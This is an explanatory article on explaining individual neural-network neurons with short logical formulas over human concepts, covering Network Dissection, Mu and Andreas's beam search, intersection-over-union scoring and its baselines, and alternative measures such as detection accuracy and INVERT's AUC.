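# Neurons that short logical formulas do not explain, and what the unexplained part means for interpretability

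## What does it mean to explain a neuron with a logical formula?

A neural network is a long series of calculations. It takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The last list is the answer, such as a score for each kind of scene that a photograph might show. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in a layer's list, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. Nobody assigns these entries a meaning in advance. Training adjusts the calculations until the answers are right, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each neuron responds to. This work is part of the field of interpretability.

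One way to explain a neuron is to describe it in words people already use. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier has high activations where a photograph shows water and low activations elsewhere. "Water" is then a fair first description. If the activations are also high on rivers but low where the water is blue, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is a better one. This is a logical formula over human concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) presents a procedure that finds such formulas automatically, and gives this one for neuron 483 in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier.

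For Mu and Andreas, a good explanation of a neuron is a description that is true of the same inputs that activate it. It covers when the neuron fires, but not how earlier layers compute its activation or what later layers do with it. For many neurons, even the best short formula matches poorly, and interpreting that failure requires knowing exactly how the matching works.

### From activations to an on/off mask

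Image classifiers of this kind are mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations (an activation map). Researchers usually treat the channel as the neuron, so a neuron in a convolutional layer has a value at every image position, while a neuron in an ordinary layer has one value per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any single number that is a function of the input, which includes weighted combinations of several neurons, but Mu and Andreas study only single neurons.

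Comparing a neuron with human concepts requires a probing dataset, a collection of inputs with concept labels. This dataset is used only to study the neuron, and it can differ from the data that trained the network, as La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. The standard probing dataset for images is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Network Dissection* by merging five existing image collections. Its 1,197 concepts cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

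Most of the labels apply pixel by pixel. "Water" is true of the pixels that show water and false of the others. Scene and texture labels apply to a full image, so "street" is true of every pixel in a photograph of a street, including the sky. Colour labels come from software that assigns each pixel one of eleven common colour names. One pixel can carry several labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black pixel on a cat's left front leg, which counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". This overlap makes logic over concepts worthwhile, because "water AND blue" would be true nowhere if no pixel had two labels.

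Each concept thus amounts to a mask over the dataset, with a 1 wherever the concept is true and a 0 everywhere else. The neuron's activations are graded, so they need a threshold before anyone can lay them over such a mask. Bau and colleagues gather a neuron's activations at every position of every image in the probing dataset and find the level that only the top 0.5% exceed. In symbols, the threshold $T_k$ for neuron $k$ satisfies

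$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,$$

where $a_k$ stands for the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. The activation map is usually much coarser than the image, so they also stretch it to the size of the concept masks, filling in the gaps by interpolation between neighbouring values. Wherever the stretched map reaches the threshold, the neuron counts as on.

The procedure sets one threshold per neuron and uses it for every image. It chooses the threshold so that the neuron's firing rate, the share of all pixels on which it counts as active, is about 0.5%, whatever the neuron responds to. A neuron may therefore be active over more than half of one photograph and nowhere in the next hundred.

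### Scoring a match

With two masks in hand, the remaining job is to measure how well they coincide. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which statisticians know as the Jaccard similarity. Write $M_n(x)$ for the neuron's mask and $C(x)$ for the concept's mask at pixel $x$. Then

$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\text{number of pixels } x \text{ where } M_n(x) = 1 \text{ and } C(x) = 1}{\text{number of pixels } x \text{ where } M_n(x) = 1 \text{ or } C(x) = 1}.$$

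The score is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. In an invented example, the image is a single row of ten pixels, and the neuron fires on pixels 3 to 7. Pixels 2 to 5 show water, but only pixel 2 of these is blue. Pixels 6 to 8 show a river, and pixel 10 shows blue sky.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
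| Neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0/7 = 0 |
| water OR river | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

For "water", the neuron and the concept are both on at three pixels (3, 4 and 5), and at least one of them is on at six pixels (2 to 7), so the IoU is 3/6, or 0.50. Two kinds of error lower it. The neuron is off at pixel 2, where there is water, and it fires at pixels 6 and 7, where there is none.

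IoU excludes pixels where both masks are off. This matters when a neuron is off on 99.5% of the dataset, because a concept that is true nowhere would agree with the neuron on 99.5% of pixels. Scored by agreement, that concept would look like an excellent explanation, but its IoU is zero.

On a real dataset, the two counts are each totalled over all images before the division, so the score is not an average of per-image scores. Bau and colleagues also correct for the fact that Broden combines several source collections, some of which have no labels of a given type. An image without any labelled parts can't fairly count against "leg", so for each concept they sum only over images with at least one label from the same category.

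### One concept per neuron

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, labels each neuron with a single concept. It scores how well the neuron marks out the pixels of each concept in Broden, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes the label. In the row of ten pixels, the label would be "water". The method needs no additional training, because it only runs the network once over the probing dataset, records the activations and compares masks.

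The method was designed to measure how far a whole layer sorts its information into human categories, one category per neuron. This requires a cut-off, so a neuron counts as a detector for its label only if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. If a neuron passes the cut-off for several concepts, only the top-ranked one becomes its label.

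### From concepts to formulas

A single label from a fixed list describes a neuron only roughly. A neuron that responds to dogs may also respond to other things, and the list may have no word for exactly what it responds to. Mu and Andreas keep the masks and the IoU but allow more candidate descriptions. Every concept is a formula, and combining formulas with AND, OR or NOT gives another formula. The explanation of a neuron is the formula with the highest IoU among those up to some maximum length. Length is the number of concepts in the formula, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has length three.

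Like a concept, a formula has a mask, which a computer works out pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts. The last two rows of the table show how combining concepts changes the score. Joining "river" to "water" with OR adds pixels 6 and 7, where the neuron fires, but also pixel 8, where it doesn't, and the IoU rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Adding AND NOT blue removes pixel 2, where the neuron doesn't fire, and the IoU rises to 0.83. OR can only enlarge a mask, so it can capture more of the neuron's firing but may also add pixels where the neuron doesn't fire. AND and AND NOT can only shrink a mask, so they can remove such pixels but may also lose some of the firing.

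The best formula is easy to define and very hard to find by trying everything. La Rosa and Gilpin give a count for formulas that grow one concept at a time and never repeat a concept. With $m$ concepts, $c$ ways of joining them and a maximum length of $n$, the number of formulas is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1}\, m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1).$$

With 1,105 concepts, three connectives and a length of only three, there are about 12 billion possible formulas for each neuron, and checking each one means comparing masks over the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin put the total in Mu and Andreas's setting at $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

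Mu and Andreas use a shortcut called beam search, which extends only a few promising formulas at each stage. It goes like this:

1. Score every single concept against the neuron, exactly as in Network Dissection, and keep the ten best. These ten are the beam.
2. Take each formula in the beam and join it to each concept on the full list, with OR, with AND and with AND NOT. Ten formulas, some 1,100 concepts and three connectives give about 33,000 candidates.
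3. Compute the IoU of every candidate and keep the ten best as the new beam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

The scores Mu and Andreas report for neuron 483 show how the search builds its final formula. Among single concepts, "water" has an IoU of 0.14, "river" 0.08 and "blue" 0.006. "Water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. (A later figure in the same paper gives 0.13 for the same neuron and formula.) "NOT blue" is a poor description by itself, with an IoU of 0.004, because it is true of most pixels in the dataset and the neuron fires on very few of them. The search can still add it in the third round because it draws each new concept from the full list, not just from the concepts that scored well alone.

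The search also determines the formula's shape, because each step attaches one more concept to the whole formula built so far, as in ((A OR B) AND C) AND NOT D. Mu and Andreas's definition allows formulas that join two compound halves, such as (A AND B) OR (C AND D), but the search cannot build this one when A, B, C and D are four different concepts.

Beam search takes far less computation than trying every formula, but it is still slow. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, estimate that a search with beam size $b$ and maximum length $n$ takes at least $(n-1) \times b$ times as long as Network Dissection. With a beam size and maximum length of ten, that is at least 90 times as long. Later studies commonly stop at length three.

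### The two settings

Mu and Andreas applied the procedure to the last hidden layer of two quite different networks. This layer feeds the final classification step.

The first network is a ResNet-18, a modest-sized convolutional image classifier trained on Places365 to recognise types of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, including neuron 483. The probing images are scene photographs from ADE20k, with Broden annotations for 1,105 concepts in four categories: scenes, objects, parts and colours. As in Network Dissection, each neuron counts as firing on its top 0.5% of pixels. The formulas combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" for future work.

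The second network performs natural language inference (NLI). It classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A BiLSTM processes each sentence word by word in both directions and condenses it into 512 numbers. The two condensed sentences, their product and their difference make up 2,048 numbers, which pass through two ordinary layers of 1,024 neurons each. The network's training data is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, with 570,000 sentence pairs. Earlier studies of neurons in language models had mostly examined the word-by-word stage. Mu and Andreas chose the second of the two later layers, where a neuron's activation depends on the sentence pair as a whole.

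Here each concept is true or false of a sentence pair instead of a pixel, so the IoU counts pairs. The probing dataset is the corpus's validation set of 10,000 pairs. The concepts cover words, parts of speech and word overlap. Each of the 2,000 most common words has two concepts, one that is true when the word occurs in the premise and one that is true when it occurs in the hypothesis. For "man", Mu and Andreas write these as pre:man and hyp:man. Each part of speech has two concepts in the same way. Four more concepts are true when the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. This overlap is also an IoU, the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in at least one. "A dog runs" and "A dog sleeps" share two words out of four, so the 0% and 25% concepts are true of the pair and the other two are false.

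Formulas for sentence pairs are read the same way as formulas for images. For example, "pre:man AND NOT hyp:man" is true when the premise mentions a man working with flowers and the hypothesis says that women are working with them. Mu and Andreas add an operator called NEIGHBORS to describe neurons that respond to a group of similar words. It replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in GloVe, a standard table of word vectors in which words used in similar ways are close together. NEIGHBORS(hyp:couch) is true when any of the five words nearest to "couch" appears in the hypothesis.

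The language setting also uses a different threshold. Its neurons end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so Mu and Andreas count any activation above zero as firing. They left out neurons that fire on fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs. Firing rates therefore start at 5% and vary between neurons, whereas in the vision setting each neuron's threshold is set so that it fires on 0.5% of pixels.

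## How much of a neuron's behaviour do short formulas capture?

In the image classifier, longer formulas match neurons better, but even the best ones match loosely. Mu and Andreas find an average IoU of 0.059 across the layer's neurons when each explanation is a single concept, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 when it can include up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Scores level off beyond ten concepts, so they use length ten for most of their work on images. They note that Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec* (2018), also found few neurons that detect more than ten concepts.

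An IoU of 0.099 is low. It means pixels where only one of the two masks is on outnumber pixels where both are on by about nine to one. If the neuron and the formula covered equally many pixels, the formula would be true at 18% of the pixels where the neuron fires, compared with 11% at an IoU of 0.059.

Part of the increase is automatic, because a search that allows ten concepts also considers every single concept, so its best score can't be lower. The search also chooses each formula on the same images used to score it, and Mu and Andreas report no scores on fresh images. The informative results are the size of the increase and the formula length at which it stops.

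Most of the improvement from longer formulas comes within the first three concepts. Mu and Andreas print the formulas for neurons 0 to 39 in order, without selecting the good ones. These 40 neurons have an average IoU of 0.055 with one concept and 0.080 with three. That increase is more than half of what the whole layer gains by length ten. The number of these neurons that miss Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 falls from 14 with one concept to two with three.

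| Neuron | What it fires for, according to Mu and Andreas | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | screens | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 106 | sports fields | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 31 | pool tables and other things | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| 0 | bars and work surfaces | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 32 | red things | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| 35 | water and other structures | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
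| 34 | beds and shelves | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.034 |

The later concepts in a formula can add very little to its score. For neuron 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar" has an IoU of 0.106. The ten-concept formula has seven more concepts, adding ticket counters and button panels and excluding desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers, but its IoU is only 0.001 higher.

Longer formulas also distinguish neurons better. With one concept, 15 of the 512 neurons get the label "pool table" and 12 get "house", and only 42% of the labels belong to a single neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique, and with ten they all are. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are more specialised than single labels suggest. This is weak evidence, though, because there are billions of possible three-concept formulas, so two neurons with slightly different masks could easily get different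 formulas even if they respond to much the same thing.

### Which neurons make sense?

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons from the image classifier by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas, because an average score doesn't show whether a neuron fires for one thing or several. They judged that 88 (69%) fire for some meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for at least some unrelated concepts.

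In 50 of the 88 meaningful neurons, the words in the formula clearly belong together. Neuron 106 shows how a formula can correct a single label. Its closest single concept is "bullring", so Network Dissection would label it a bullring detector. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings with pitches, baseball fields and stadiums, the batter's box, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, then excludes football fields and railings. The neuron seems to fire for sports fields in general.

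Another 28 neurons respond to something that people can see in the images but wouldn't guess from the formula. The formula for neuron 102 is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", with an IoU of 0.12. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them.

The remaining ten fire for specialised versions of a labelled concept, with formulas of the form "A AND NOT B". For example, neuron 483 fires for water that isn't blue, and neuron 432 has the formula "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed", with an IoU of 0.15.

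Mu and Andreas report that 39% of the 128 neurons in the full sample have formulas with coherent wording, 22% have formulas that make sense only visually, and 8% are the specialised neurons. For the 22%, a person had to look at the pictures and supply the missing idea. The formula makes sense by itself only for the other two groups, which together contain 60 neurons, or 47% of the sample.

Even when the word that best describes a neuron is on the list, the search may drop it because longer formulas without it fit the neuron's mask better. The best single concept for neuron 32 is "red", and Mu and Andreas agree that the neuron fires for red things. But the best three-concept formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058 against 0.045 for "red". The ten-concept formula adds throne rooms, telephone booths and buses, among others, and still doesn't mention the colour.

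IoU also separates coherent neurons from polysemantic ones poorly. Among neurons 0 to 39, the 15 with coherent wording have an average three-concept IoU of 0.10. The 12 that make sense only visually average 0.07, as do the 13 polysemantic ones. Neuron 192, with the formula "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", scores 0.06, although "tall structures" is an obvious reading.

The 69/31 split depends on human judgement, and some of the judgements are debatable. Mu and Andreas count neuron 27 as meaningful because its formula, "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct", suggests dome-like things to them. They count neuron 439, "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront", as polysemantic. Someone else might well swap the two. Mu and Andreas report no measure of how often two people would agree, and a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference complained that their paper had no experiments with end users. A survey of the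 field, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), also notes that they didn't validate how well grounded their explanations are.

The split also covers only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues score formulas on lower activation bands too, and a neuron that looks coherent in its highest activations may not be coherent in lower ones.

### Formulas for sentence pairs

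In the language network, scores also rise with formula length, but Mu and Andreas find that they don't level off in the same way and are still rising past 30 concepts. A formula that long is hardly readable, so most of their examples use up to five concepts.

These results come from a small part of the layer. Mu and Andreas leave out the many neurons that are "dead" or fire too rarely. They print the first 25 or so that qualify, the last of which is neuron 390 out of 1,024.

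The four examples in the table show how much the formulas can differ. NN stands for a singular noun, NNS for a plural noun and JJ for an adjective. The descriptions are Mu and Andreas's own. Three of the formulas are shortened here but are true of the same sentence pairs.

| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | hyp:dancing OR (NOT pre:woman AND (hyp:eating OR (pre:man AND NOT hyp:man))) | 0.123 | gender-sensitive |
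| 15 | (hyp:eating OR hyp:sitting OR hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sits) AND (NOT pre:sits) | 0.239 | sitting only in hypothesis |
| 99 | pre:tv OR pre:basket OR (overlap-75% AND NOT (hyp:JJ OR pre:people)) | 0.118 | high overlap |
| 473 | (pre:NN OR pre:NNS) AND NOT (hyp:sleeping OR hyp:alone OR hyp:nobody) | 0.586 | unclear |

The formulas for neurons 870, 15 and 99 describe simple rules. The network's last step multiplies each neuron's activation by one weight per answer, so the weights show which answer a neuron favours. Neuron 870 favours contradiction, and its formula mostly covers cases where the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't. Neuron 15 also favours contradiction, and fires when the hypothesis has someone eating, sitting or sleeping. Neuron 99 favours entailment, and fires when the two sentences share most of their words. These rules are shortcuts that often give the right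 answer on this dataset without requiring the network to work out what the sentences mean.

The formulas are readable but far from complete. One strongly activating example for neuron 870 pairs "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" with "A woman tearing down a giant display". The formula is false for this pair because the premise has "guy" instead of "man". The neuron may respond to a gender mismatch that the word "man" only partly captures. For neuron 99, one of the two printed examples is a pair of sentences about a woman riding a bike in a jacket. They share only about half of their distinct words, so the formula's 75% condition also fails.

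Neuron 473 has the opposite problem. Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most descriptions of a scene contain a noun, and few hypotheses use any of those three words, so a reader learns almost nothing from the formula about what the neuron does. Mu and Andreas list it among the neurons that their concepts don't explain well. Yet its IoU is nearly five times that of neuron 870, and the highest among the examples in the body of their paper. This is awkward because they treat IoU as a measure of how interpretable a neuron is, and go on to compare it with the network's accuracy.

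The excluded words "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset, and neuron 473's largest weight counts against contradiction. The neuron may therefore fire by default and switch off when the hypothesis contains a typical sign of contradiction. Mu and Andreas don't propose this reading, and it wouldn't explain why the neuron stays off for other pairs that satisfy the formula.

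Neurons 280 and 390 are odd in a similar way to neuron 473. The formula for neuron 280, which has an IoU of 0.420, is true when the premise has a singular noun and the hypothesis lacks the word "for", personal pronouns and verbs in their base form, or when the sentences share more than 75% of their words. The formula for neuron 390 has an IoU of 0.422 and contains a similar mix of prepositions, possessives and proper nouns. When formulas are limited to one concept, 17 neurons have the same best explanation, that the premise contains a singular noun.

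### How neurons resist explanation

Some neurons score low at every formula length. Neuron 34 starts at 0.028 with "bed" and reaches only 0.034 with ten concepts, including children's rooms, dormitories, cushions and pantries. Neuron 35 starts at 0.019 with "beach" and reaches 0.039 after the search adds tents, caravans, hovels, watering holes and a junkyard. In both cases, the formula misses most of the neuron's firing, is true in many places where the neuron is off, or both.

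For other neurons, the formula fits fairly well and is easy to read, but lists unrelated things. Neuron 31's three-concept formula is "pool table OR arcade machine OR television camera", with an IoU of 0.124. Neuron 21 fires for bookcases and fire stations, and its ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.116. Both scores are above the layer's ten-concept average of 0.099, and IoU is the only measure the search uses. But neither formula shows why its items would go together. There may be a common visual pattern that nobody has spotted, as with the rails, or there may be none.

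Other neurons, such as 473, have formulas that score well but are nearly uninformative. Network Dissection's cut-off would reject neurons 34 and 35, which Mu and Andreas also mark as polysemantic, but it would accept neurons 31 and 473. Counting the unexplained neurons in a layer therefore requires reading the formulas as well as the scores.

### What might account for the gap?

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the vision neurons' behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest three possible causes. The activations may be noisy, so that some of the firing follows no pattern. The neurons may make mistakes, as a water detector would if it fired on a shiny floor. Or they may detect concepts that Broden doesn't label.

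These causes would call for different responses. If the rest of the firing is noise, no formula over any list of concepts will capture it. If a neuron misfires, "water" could be a fair description of what it detects and still get a low IoU, and a formula that also covered the mistakes would score higher. If a concept is missing, new labels should help. The vertical rails are direct evidence that missing concepts are part of the problem, but Mu and Andreas don't test how much each cause contributes.

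They also point out that no formula for a single neuron, however good, can reveal a concept that the network spreads across several. So they warn against taking the lack of an explanation as proof that the network doesn't encode a concept.

The same NeurIPS reviewer also worried that the search might miss better formulas, especially for language. La Rosa and Gilpin later explained that beam search doesn't guarantee the best formula, so the one it returns may describe only part of what the neuron matches. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses the missing concepts by replacing the fixed list with an open vocabulary. The activation bands of La Rosa and colleagues address another possible cause of the unexplained behaviour, which is that only a neuron's strongest activations are counted as firing.

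## What do high and low scores say about whether a neuron is explained?

The uninformative formula for neuron 473 in the language network has an IoU of 0.586, while the sensible one for neuron 483 in the image classifier has only 0.16. These scores can't be compared directly because IoU depends on how often a neuron fires as well as on how well the formula matches it. Every language neuron that Mu and Andreas studied fires at least ten times as often as the image neurons do.

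### What an unrelated formula scores

Let $p$ be the neuron's firing rate, $q$ the share of pixels or sentence pairs where the formula is true, and $o$ the share where the neuron fires and the formula is true. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{p + q - o}.$$

If a formula is true everywhere, $q$ is 1 and the formula overlaps with all of the neuron's firing, so $o = p$ and the IoU equals $p$. For an image neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels, such a formula has an IoU of 0.005, close to the 0.004 that "NOT blue" scores for neuron 483.

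Now suppose that the formula is true only in some places and has no connection with the neuron. The neuron fires equally often inside and outside those places, so $o = pq$ and

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

This value rises with $q$ and reaches $p$ only when $q$ is 1. An unrelated formula can therefore score above the neuron's firing rate only by chance.

IoU can also be at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$ divided by the larger, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller mask and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. If grass covers 5% of the pixels in a dataset, a neuron that fires only on grass scores at most 0.1 for "grass", because the threshold leaves the neuron on for only 0.5% of pixels.

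| Case | Neuron fires on | Formula true on | IoU if unrelated | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image neuron, rare concept | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.003 | 1 |
| Image neuron, common concept | 0.5% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Language neuron that seldom fires, broad formula | 5% | 90% | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Language neuron that often fires, broad formula | 60% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The image classifier's ten-concept formulas score only 0.099 on average, but that is about twenty times what an unrelated formula should score. Some of that margin could be luck, because the search picks the best of a huge number of formulas, and the average scene label in Broden applies to only 38 images. By contrast, for a language neuron that fires on 10% of sentence pairs, a formula that is always true would also score about 0.1.

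### Neuron 473's score

Neuron 473's formula requires only that the premise contain a noun and the hypothesis lack three uncommon words, so it probably holds for at least 90% of sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas don't report that percentage or the neuron's firing rate, so the rest of this analysis is inference.

If the formula holds for 90% of pairs, the ceiling implies that a neuron with an IoU of 0.586 fires on at least 53% of all pairs. If the neuron fires on 63%, an unrelated formula that also holds for 90% of pairs would score 0.586 too, so the whole score could come from how often the neuron fires.

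The formula could still carry some information. If the neuron fired on 53% of pairs, it would never fire on the 10% where the formula is false, which would fit the idea that it fires by default. But learning that the formula is true would raise the chance of firing only from 53% to 59%. Mu and Andreas have released their code and data, so anyone could settle the question by counting the pairs on which neuron 473 fires.

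The search can choose a broad formula for any language neuron. Its first round scores the concept "the premise contains a singular noun", which is true of many pairs. A neuron that fires often will therefore get a high score even if nothing on the concept list describes it. This may also explain why neurons 280 and 390 score about 0.42. Default labels, the broad formulas that the search also returns for untrained networks, have the same problem.

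A low score also suggests that a neuron fires rarely. Neuron 870, the gender-sensitive one, has an IoU of 0.123. It probably doesn't fire on much more than 12% of pairs, because otherwise a broad formula would have scored higher than the one about men and women. The study only includes neurons that fire on at least 5% of pairs, so this neuron's score is between one and two and a half times what an always-true formula would get, a surprisingly wide range for one of the study's clearest examples.

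### Splitting IoU in two

La Rosa and colleagues measure separately the two kinds of error that lower an IoU:

$$\text{activation coverage} = \frac{o}{p}, \qquad \text{detection accuracy} = \frac{o}{q}.$$

Activation coverage is the share of the neuron's firing that falls where the formula is true. Detection accuracy is the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires. The imaginary grass neuron has a coverage of 1 and a detection accuracy of 0.1, which describes it much better than an IoU of 0.1 does. The three scores are related by

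$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{accuracy}} - 1,$$

so IoU is never higher than the lower of the other two.

La Rosa and colleagues computed these scores for the last layer of a ResNet-18, using the same 0.5% threshold as Mu and Andreas. They also report samples coverage, the share of images with a region matching the formula in which the neuron fires somewhere in that region.

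| Explanation | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Samples coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Three concepts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

About 85% of the average neuron's firing occurs where its three-concept formula is false, and the neuron is off on 82% of the pixels where the formula is true. Both figures are based only on the neuron's strongest activations.

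The formulas are still related to when the neurons fire. A formula unrelated to its neuron would have a detection accuracy equal to the firing rate, 0.005, while the average is 0.18, or 36 times as high. So a neuron is typically far more likely to fire where its formula holds than elsewhere, but most of its firing happens where the formula doesn't hold.

In the table, going from one concept to three raises IoU by 60% but coverage by only one percentage point, so little of the gain comes from extra coverage. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the length of the formula, but a better balance between the two measures may also contribute. Scores vary more between neurons with single concepts (the standard deviation for coverage is 0.17, against 0.10 with three), so many single concepts may do well on one measure and badly on the other. A formula that scores more evenly on both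 gets a higher IoU even if it covers no more of the firing.

### Where the 0.04 cutoff comes from

Bau and colleagues don't derive Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04. They say that a different cutoff would change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank, and Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim. That is a reasonable defence of the cutoff for comparing networks, but it gives no reason to think that a neuron at 0.05 is explained and one at 0.03 isn't.

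Researchers have used the 4% cutoff for individual neurons anyway. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) leaves out units with an IoU below 4% when it lists the concepts that a layer detects. One unit it presents as an airplane detector has an IoU of 9.0%. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses the same cutoff and counts 407 of 512 learned concept detectors for a ResNet-18 as interpretable.

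Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that representing a concept must involve more than highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases. This figure slightly understates the overlap, because if two masks of equal size have an IoU of 0.04, 7.7% of each lies inside the other, but the objection still holds. Freiesleben would also want evidence that removing the neuron removes the concept's role in the network's predictions, which no measure of overlap can provide.

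For a neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels, the 0.04 cutoff is eight times the score of an always-true formula, so a neuron that passes has probably not done so by chance. But a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels can never pass for this neuron, however well it describes it, because its score must be below 0.5 divided by 12.5, which is 0.04. The cutoff is useless in the language setting, because every neuron there fires on at least 5% of pairs, so an always-true formula would pass for all of them.

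Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. They showed people 15 images for each neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. For neurons with an agreed human description, people accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by other people in the same two layers. Bau and colleagues don't break these ratings down by IoU, so the ratings don't show whether 0.04 is a good cutoff.

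The ratings also miss cases where the label is true but the neuron is off. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that people who see only the images where a neuron fires can judge only activation coverage, meaning how well the label fits those images.

### Counting images instead of pixels

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected to judging formulas by the same score that the search maximises. They proposed detection accuracy instead. Among images with pixels that match the formula, it is the share in which the neuron fires on at least one of those pixels. La Rosa and colleagues later called this measure samples coverage.

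Whether longer formulas look better depends heavily on the score. In a ResNet-18, the three-concept formula has a higher IoU than the single concept for 99.8% of neurons. By the image count, the three-concept formula is better for only 43% of neurons and the single concept for 56%. Makinwa and colleagues also found a fairly even split in three other networks. As formulas grow to ten concepts, average IoU keeps rising while the image count generally falls.

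They then tested which score is more closely correlated with the network's accuracy. For each neuron, they measured accuracy on the images that both make the neuron fire and match its formula. Across neurons with three-concept formulas, this accuracy has a correlation of 0.49 with the image count, but only 0.12 with IoU. On images that meet at least one of these conditions, the correlations are much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27.

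The image count is weak because one overlapping pixel is enough for an image to count, so a neuron can easily match a concept that fills the whole picture. La Rosa and colleagues note that most of Network Dissection's labels are scenes, which fill the whole picture, and this may partly explain why single concepts do so well. The count also doesn't measure firing outside the formula. When Makinwa and colleagues used the count to choose between the formulas in the beam, 438 of the 512 neurons got a single concept, and the correlations with the network's accuracy dropped.

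### Ranking activations instead of thresholding them

Another option is to drop the on/off mask. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, present a method called INVERT, which gives each image one activation, usually the average over all positions, and measures how well this number separates images with the concept from images without it. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It has a simple meaning:

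$$\text{AUC} = P\big(a(x^{+}) > a(x^{-})\big),$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x^{+}$ is a random image for which the formula is true and $x^{-}$ is a random image for which it is false. A score of 1 means that every image with the concept outranks every image without it, and 0.5 is what an unrelated formula would get. INVERT searches for formulas as Mu and Andreas do, but it needs only image labels, not pixel masks.

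Bykov and colleagues worry that the small IoUs common in this field could be coincidences. AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U test statistic, so they can report a p-value, which measures how surprising a score would be if the neuron and formula were unrelated. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor explanation has a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's explanations all have p-values below 0.005.

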